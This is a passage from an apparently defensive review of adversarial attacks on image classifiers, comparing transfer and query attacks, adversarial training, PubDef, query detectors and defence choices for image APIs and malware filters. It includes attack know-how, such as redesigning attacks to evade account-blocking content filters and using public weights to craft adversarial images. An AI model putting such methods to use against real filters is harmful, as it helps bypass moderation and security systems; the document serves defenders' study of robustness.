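In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied why models adversarially trained on very small changes made better surrogates than ordinary models. They argue that adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but also makes its gradients less similar to the target's, which hinders transfer, and that with mild training the first effect is larger. They suggest that the similarity falls because adversarial examples lie away from the natural distribution of pictures, so the surrogate learns from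 shifted data.

The upper bound on transfer doesn't capture this benefit because it treats the surrogate and the target the same way. A smoother surrogate therefore lowers the bound, even though it can make the attack more successful. This is another reason not to infer changes in the true success rate from changes in the bound.

A larger experiment also found that robust models make good surrogates. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and compared them with normally trained versions. The transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered pictures, so lower figures mean better transfer.

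| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, especially other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues think this is because robust models rely on features that many models share. In one picture of an ostrich, a robust network relied most on the head, body and legs, while its ordinary counterpart relied more on feather texture and background. Relying on shared features would increase gradient similarity as well as smoothness, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

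The adversarial training was mild, with a budget of only 2/255. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account, in which a little adversarial training helps a surrogate most. The 13.2 per cent is also less alarming than it looks, because the attack could change each value by eight times as much as the targets had been trained to withstand.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found a different pattern when they tested nine attacks in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, the attacks produced an average error rate of 77 per cent with ordinary surrogates and 28 per cent with the best of three defended surrogates. On ImageNet, the figures were 57 and 32 per cent. Defended surrogates did better only against defended targets, by a few percentage points on average.

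The strength of the defences may explain much of the disagreement. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from a public ranking of robustness to attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and many of these models were probably trained for budgets of that size. Such training could make their gradients different enough from those of ordinary models to outweigh any benefit from smoothness. The attack budgets on ImageNet also differed: Fenaux and colleagues used 4/255, while Awad and colleagues used 16/255.

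Fenaux and colleagues then tested whether more robust surrogates work better against defended targets. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy and picked one surrogate at random from each tenth of the ranking. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness is not an important factor. But with only ten surrogates, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. It also compared defended models only with one another. If a little adversarial training improves transfer and more makes it worse, as Zhang and colleagues propose, a test that leaves out models with only mild adversarial training would miss the improvement.

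## Which attack should a provider harden against?

In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, adversarial training gave the best protection against both transfer and query attacks. But it also lowered clean accuracy by about nine points and required a lot of computation. Some providers will not accept this, so they have to decide which attack to train against and whether they can deal with the other outside the classifier.

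### Three answers

A provider could restrict queries and train the classifier only against transfer attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues make the best case for this with PubDef, which leaves query attacks to rate limits and monitoring. Only the classifier can stop a transferred picture, so it makes sense to focus the training on transfer attacks, and this lowers accuracy on honest customers' unaltered pictures only slightly.

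If the restrictions fail, adding noise to the inputs still gives some protection. With noise of size 0.01, PubDef resists Square Attack about as well as an adversarially trained classifier does, and its clean accuracy is higher, at 92.6 per cent compared with 85.2.

Transfer attacks keep improving, so a provider that relies on resistance to transfer has to keep testing against new ones. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, 2025) reports a method that uses a single surrogate and beats the best earlier method by 19.1 percentage points. PubDef also covers only ℓ∞ changes, and its weights must stay secret. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can reverse-engineer the weights once the model runs on customers' devices.

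Alternatively, the provider could train one model against both transfer and query attacks. The provider then wouldn't have to guess which method attackers will use or catch them while they search, and would keep some protection if the weights leaked. Ali, Azad and colleagues study ways of detecting query attacks in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, but call adversarial training the most successful defence, whether or not the attacker has the weights.

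A provider whose customers depend on confidence scores might prefer to keep the scores and defend mainly against query attacks. This is most attractive when attackers need one particular wrong answer, such as the name of an employee whose face opens a door. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), a well-known transfer attack called MIM fooled some models up to 87.9 per cent of the time when any wrong class would do, but only about 20 per cent at best when it had to produce a chosen class. A query attacker can keep searching until the chosen class appears.

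Adding noise to inputs is an easy first defence against query attacks, and altering the scores is another option. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, noise of size 0.01 raised an undefended classifier's accuracy after 1,000 queries from 0.2 to 53.2 per cent, but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.3 to 92.0 per cent. Without noise, the same classifier's accuracy fell to zero under the worst transfer attack. Defending mainly against queries is therefore a poor choice when the attacker would be satisfied with any wrong class.

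### Putting numbers on the choice

The single-model results from Zimmer and Karame allow a worked comparison. The accuracies below are fractions of all test pictures.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean | Transfer | Query | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 (default) | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Tuned settings | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
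| Adversarial training | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Suppose that a share q of attacks are query attacks and the rest are transfer attacks. If T and Q are a classifier's transfer and query accuracy, its average robust accuracy is

(1 − q)·T + q·Q.

Overall robust accuracy is 0.48 − 0.35q for the learning rate of 0.0001 and 0.26q for the default, where q is the share of attacked pictures that face a query attack. The share is counted in pictures rather than requests because a single query attack sends hundreds of requests. The two accuracies are equal when q is 0.48/0.61, or about 0.79, so the lower learning rate gives better robust accuracy only if fewer than about 79 per cent of attacks are query attacks.

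The threshold matters only if the provider can change just the learning rate. The tuned model averages 0.51 − 0.21q, which is higher than the average for either learning rate at every value of q. Adversarial training averages 0.69 − 0.01q, which is higher still.

Fixing q also means assuming that attackers don't react to what the provider deploys. If the provider lowers the learning rate, an attacker who can use either attack will switch to queries, and the classifier's accuracy will be 0.13 no matter how rare query attacks were before. The last column is the right comparison for such attackers. Accuracy there is 0.00 for the default model, 0.13 for the low learning rate, 0.30 for the tuned model and 0.68 for adversarial training.

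If the attacker tries both methods on every picture, even the lower figure is only an upper bound on accuracy. For the tuned model, 0.51 of the pictures survive transfer and 0.30 survive queries, and all of them should come from the 0.87 that it labels correctly without an attack. Since 0.51 and 0.30 add up to less than 0.87, the two groups need not overlap, and accuracy against both attacks could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30. For adversarial training, the groups must overlap by at least 0.69 + 0.68 − 0.86 = 0.51, so its accuracy against both is between 0.51 and 0.68.

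Clean accuracy can still decide the matter, because most pictures come from honest customers. Let a be the share of pictures that attackers send, and let a successful attack cost the provider k times as much as an ordinary mistake. Replacing the default model is worthwhile when

k > (1 − a)·(clean accuracy lost) / (a · robust accuracy gained).

Suppose one picture in a thousand is an attack, and half of the attacks are transfer attacks and half are query attacks. Adversarial training is then worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 160 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The threshold is about 290 times for the tuned model and about 690 times for the low learning rate. The harm ratio is probably below all three thresholds for a service that sorts holiday photographs, but it might exceed them all for a filter for illegal images.

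The query figures don't apply to a label-only interface, so a provider that returns only labels can use the transfer column but has to measure query accuracy again. The choice of learning rate depends on the gap in query accuracy between the two models, since the break-even share is 0.48/(0.48 + gap). With scores, the gap is 0.13. If hiding the scores halved the gap, the break-even share would rise to 0.88. If the gap disappeared, the lower learning rate would be the better choice for any mix that included some transfer attacks. The size of the gap without scores won't be known until someone runs a label-only test.

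### Can a provider stop queries by other means?

Fenaux and colleagues concentrate on transfer attacks partly because they think rate limits can deal with most query attacks, but they don't test this. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, in October 2023 Facebook allowed up to 1,000 photographs in an album and X allowed 2,400 posts a day. RayS needed a median of 328 queries, so an attacker could finish well within either limit if the platform had no other defence.

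A limit of 20 queries a day would stretch the same attack to 17 days, or force the attacker to open 17 accounts. Such a limit might work for a phone's face lock, which its owner uses a few dozen times a day at most. An image API can't impose one, because honest customers may send thousands of pictures an hour.

The provider could instead look for query attacks as they happen. An attacker usually sends hundreds of near-copies of one picture, which most customers have no reason to do. Ali and colleagues describe several detectors that compare each new query with a record of past ones. One of them, AdvQDet, uses a neural network to reduce every picture to a short list of numbers. If a new list is very close to an old one, the service treats the query as an attack and repeats its answer to the earlier picture, so the attacker learns nothing from the change.

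AdvQDet reports that its detector typically catches an attack by the third query. It estimates that storing 100 queries from each of a million users would take about 95 gigabytes, or roughly a kilobyte per query. It does not report how often the detector mistakes an honest customer for an attacker. Such mistakes could be a problem for someone who submits successive frames of a video.

The evidence on the detectors' reliability is mixed. Ali and colleagues tested three detectors whose developers had claimed complete protection, and found that attackers who adapted to them could still succeed on a substantial share of pictures. Adding random changes to the input, such as cropping and resizing, reduced attack success by up to 26.5 per cent. Detection therefore seems to make attacks take more effort, but a provider would be unwise to rely on it instead of making the classifier robust to query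 attacks. The developers also did not design these detectors to catch transfer attacks, which may need only one submission.

### When a blocked query costs more

Where a service suspends accounts for forbidden pictures, as social networks do, an attacker has more to worry about than the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues propose measuring the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

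Q_total is the number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number the filter classifies as forbidden. Every query costs c₀, and a flagged query costs an additional c_flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published policies of Facebook and X that c_flagged is between 1,000 and 10,000 times c₀.

Suppose each query costs 1 (c₀) and each flagged query costs an additional 1,000 (c_flagged). In the ImageNet test, RayS sent 328 queries and the classifier flagged 244, for a total cost of 244,328. HopSkipJump sent 3,591 queries and the classifier flagged 1,789, for a total of nearly 1.8 million. Flagged queries account for more than 99 per cent of the cost in both cases.

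At such prices, an attacker would send more harmless queries to avoid a few flagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to do this, and tested the original and redesigned versions of RayS on a commercial detector of adult images. Both versions changed the images by about 32/255, which is four times the common budget and large enough for a person to notice.

| Attack on the commercial detector | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed at seven violations each |
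|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Redesigned RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

Needing twelve accounts is an obstacle, but an attacker can buy them. Making more harmless queries to avoid flagged ones is a much worse trade for attacks that use straight-line (ℓ₂) distance. On ImageNet, the redesigned HopSkipJump made about a third fewer flagged queries than the original but more than 1,400 times as many harmless ones. By these figures, it is cheaper than the original only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio is within the estimated range but above its low end.

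Debenedetti and colleagues suggest judging defences by how many flagged queries an attacker needs to succeed. A provider could measure this on its own classifier and set the blocking threshold accordingly.

Blocking accounts does much less against transfer attacks than against query attacks, because a transfer attacker risks a violation only when submitting a finished picture. Suppose an attacker needs any one of many forbidden pictures to pass and can fail seven times on an account. In the PubDef tests on CIFAR-10, the worst transfer attack fooled the adversarially trained classifier on about 19 per cent of the pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 78 per cent chance of at least one success in seven attempts. Against PubDef, the success rate per picture is about 8 per cent, which lowers that chance to 43 per cent. A provider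 that punishes failed queries strongly therefore has good reason to put more effort into resisting transfer.

An attacker might also try to train a private surrogate on the filter's answers. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this requires submitting forbidden pictures as well as permitted ones, so the filter would flag many of those queries too.

### Do the two attacks stay separate?

Restricting queries won't stop an attack that needs only a few, because no practical rate limit is that low. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* introduced such an attack, BASES, which is one of the hybrid attacks Djilani and colleagues tested. BASES combines up to 20 surrogates and uses the target's answers to adjust how much each one counts. The paper reports successful targeted attacks after three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods needed.

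In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) dispute claims of this kind. They argue that researchers had tested such attacks under favourable conditions, with little attention to the choice of surrogates or to robust targets, and had not checked whether the queries were necessary. In 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they compared the attacks with simpler ones that don't use queries to refine the image. The benchmark includes surrogates that are similar to the target and others that aren't, sets consistent query budgets, and records the success rate and the average number of queries per success.

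Brau and colleagues found that refining the image with queries brought little or no benefit, and that existing methods did poorly in the harder settings. In earlier tests by Djilani and colleagues, BASES likewise did no better against their adversarially trained model than LGV, which sends no queries.

The evidence that surrogates help query attacks is stronger than the evidence that queries help transfer attacks, since the best query attacks in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark used surrogates. A few queries seem to add little to a transfer attack, but a good surrogate can save many queries in a long attack. A provider that actually limits attackers to a few queries can therefore treat the remaining threat as a transfer attack, while one that allows hundreds should expect some attackers to do better than Square Attack, which uses no surrogate.

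Hardening against transfer attacks may also help against hybrid attacks, because it makes the surrogate less useful for guiding queries. This may explain why hybrid attacks no longer outperformed Square Attack on adversarially trained models in Djilani and colleagues' tests.

### Does it help to conceal the defence?

Because transfer attacks tend to work better with a surrogate trained like the target, a provider might hope to gain by keeping its defence secret. Fenaux and colleagues studied this as a game. The provider deploys a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate. These are the target's average error rates on ImageNet for one transfer attack, VNI-FGSM, which the attacker wants to raise and the provider to lower:

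| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the provider announces that it uses a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41 per cent. If the provider doesn't disclose its choice, its best strategy is to choose at random, using an undefended model 21.5 per cent of the time. The expected error rate is then 36.07 per cent whichever surrogate the attacker picks, so concealment lowers it by 0.34 percentage points.

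Concealment helped in 11 of 18 cases across nine attacks and two data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that openness can harm security, and in their game it does, but only very slightly.

It also comes more from the rules of the game than from openness. The open provider has to commit to one model, while the secretive provider may choose at random. A provider that published its odds of choosing each model and hid only which model it picked would do just as well as one that revealed nothing, because the best random plan is already designed for an attacker who knows the odds.

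Choosing between models at random can help more when their weaknesses are very different. If a provider secretly chooses between the two learning rates in the worked example, using 0.0001 with probability 0.43 and 0.1 otherwise, its expected accuracy is about 0.20 against either attack. The two models alone have worst-case accuracies of 0.13 and 0.00. But the tuned model achieves 0.30 without secrecy, and a query attacker might work out which model was running.

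A provider can gain far more by testing its classifier with the right surrogates than by hiding its defence. Defended CIFAR-10 models had an average error rate of 12.28 per cent without any attack. The best attack raised it to 16.89 per cent with undefended surrogates and to 29.47 per cent with defended ones. Fenaux and colleagues therefore urge researchers to include defended surrogates in their tests. A provider should do the same, since an attacker can try both kinds without being told about the defence.

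### Applying this to three services

The first case is a public image API that returns scores. Its customers legitimately send large numbers of pictures, and ordinary picture content gives the provider no reason to suspend an account. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the 500 queries in Zimmer and Karame's test would cost 75 cents. Attackers can use whichever attack works better, so the provider should compare defenses by the lower of their accuracies under the two attacks, and choose adversarial training if it can accept the loss of clean accuracy.

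If it can't, PubDef with a little input noise is the most promising alternative, though the only published test of the combination against query attacks used Square Attack. Lowering the learning rate would be a mistake here, because it weakens the classifier against query attacks, which the service makes easy.

A label-only malware filter that blocks accounts after failures is in nearly the opposite position, because query attacks use up accounts quickly and the Square Attack figures don't apply. Sitawarin and colleagues cite malware detection as an example of a task that fits their assumptions, since the service catches an attacker as soon as an attempt fails. Restricting queries and training against transfer attacks is the natural choice, unless the attacker can buy a copy of the filter and search it for a weakness in private.

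Malware authors are not limited by a pixel budget, so the provider would need to generate realistic altered files for both training and testing. False alarms also matter more when they lead to blocking. If the filter wrongly flags one per cent of harmless files, an honest customer who submits 700 will average seven violations. A defence that lowers clean accuracy could therefore drive away customers as well as attackers, so the provider should set the blocking threshold after hardening the classifier.

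The right defence for a service built on a public model depends on how much the provider has changed the model. If the provider runs the published weights unaltered, an attacker can download them, compute the exact gradient, use it to make an adversarial image, and submit only the finished image. Hiding scores, limiting queries and monitoring for suspicious traffic don't prevent this, and PubDef doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. Such a provider needs an adversarially trained model, and should judge it by tests that give the attacker full access to the weights, not by its results against transfer or query attacks.

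Even if the provider has trained the public model further on its own data, the original is likely to be an unusually good surrogate. The provider could add it to the models that supply examples for PubDef's training, and should include it in the tests. Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that nobody can test every possible surrogate, so a provider should test some that closely resemble its model and some that don't.

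Cox and Bunzel measure resemblance with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks respond to the same pictures and gives a score from 0 to 1. Most pairs of convolutional image networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. They suggest treating surrogates above about 0.55 as similar and those below about 0.35 as dissimilar, and testing with at least one of each and preferably five or more in total. They report no experiments with this proposal, but it would guard against the obvious error of testing the service only with unrelated models when the attacker can download its parent model.
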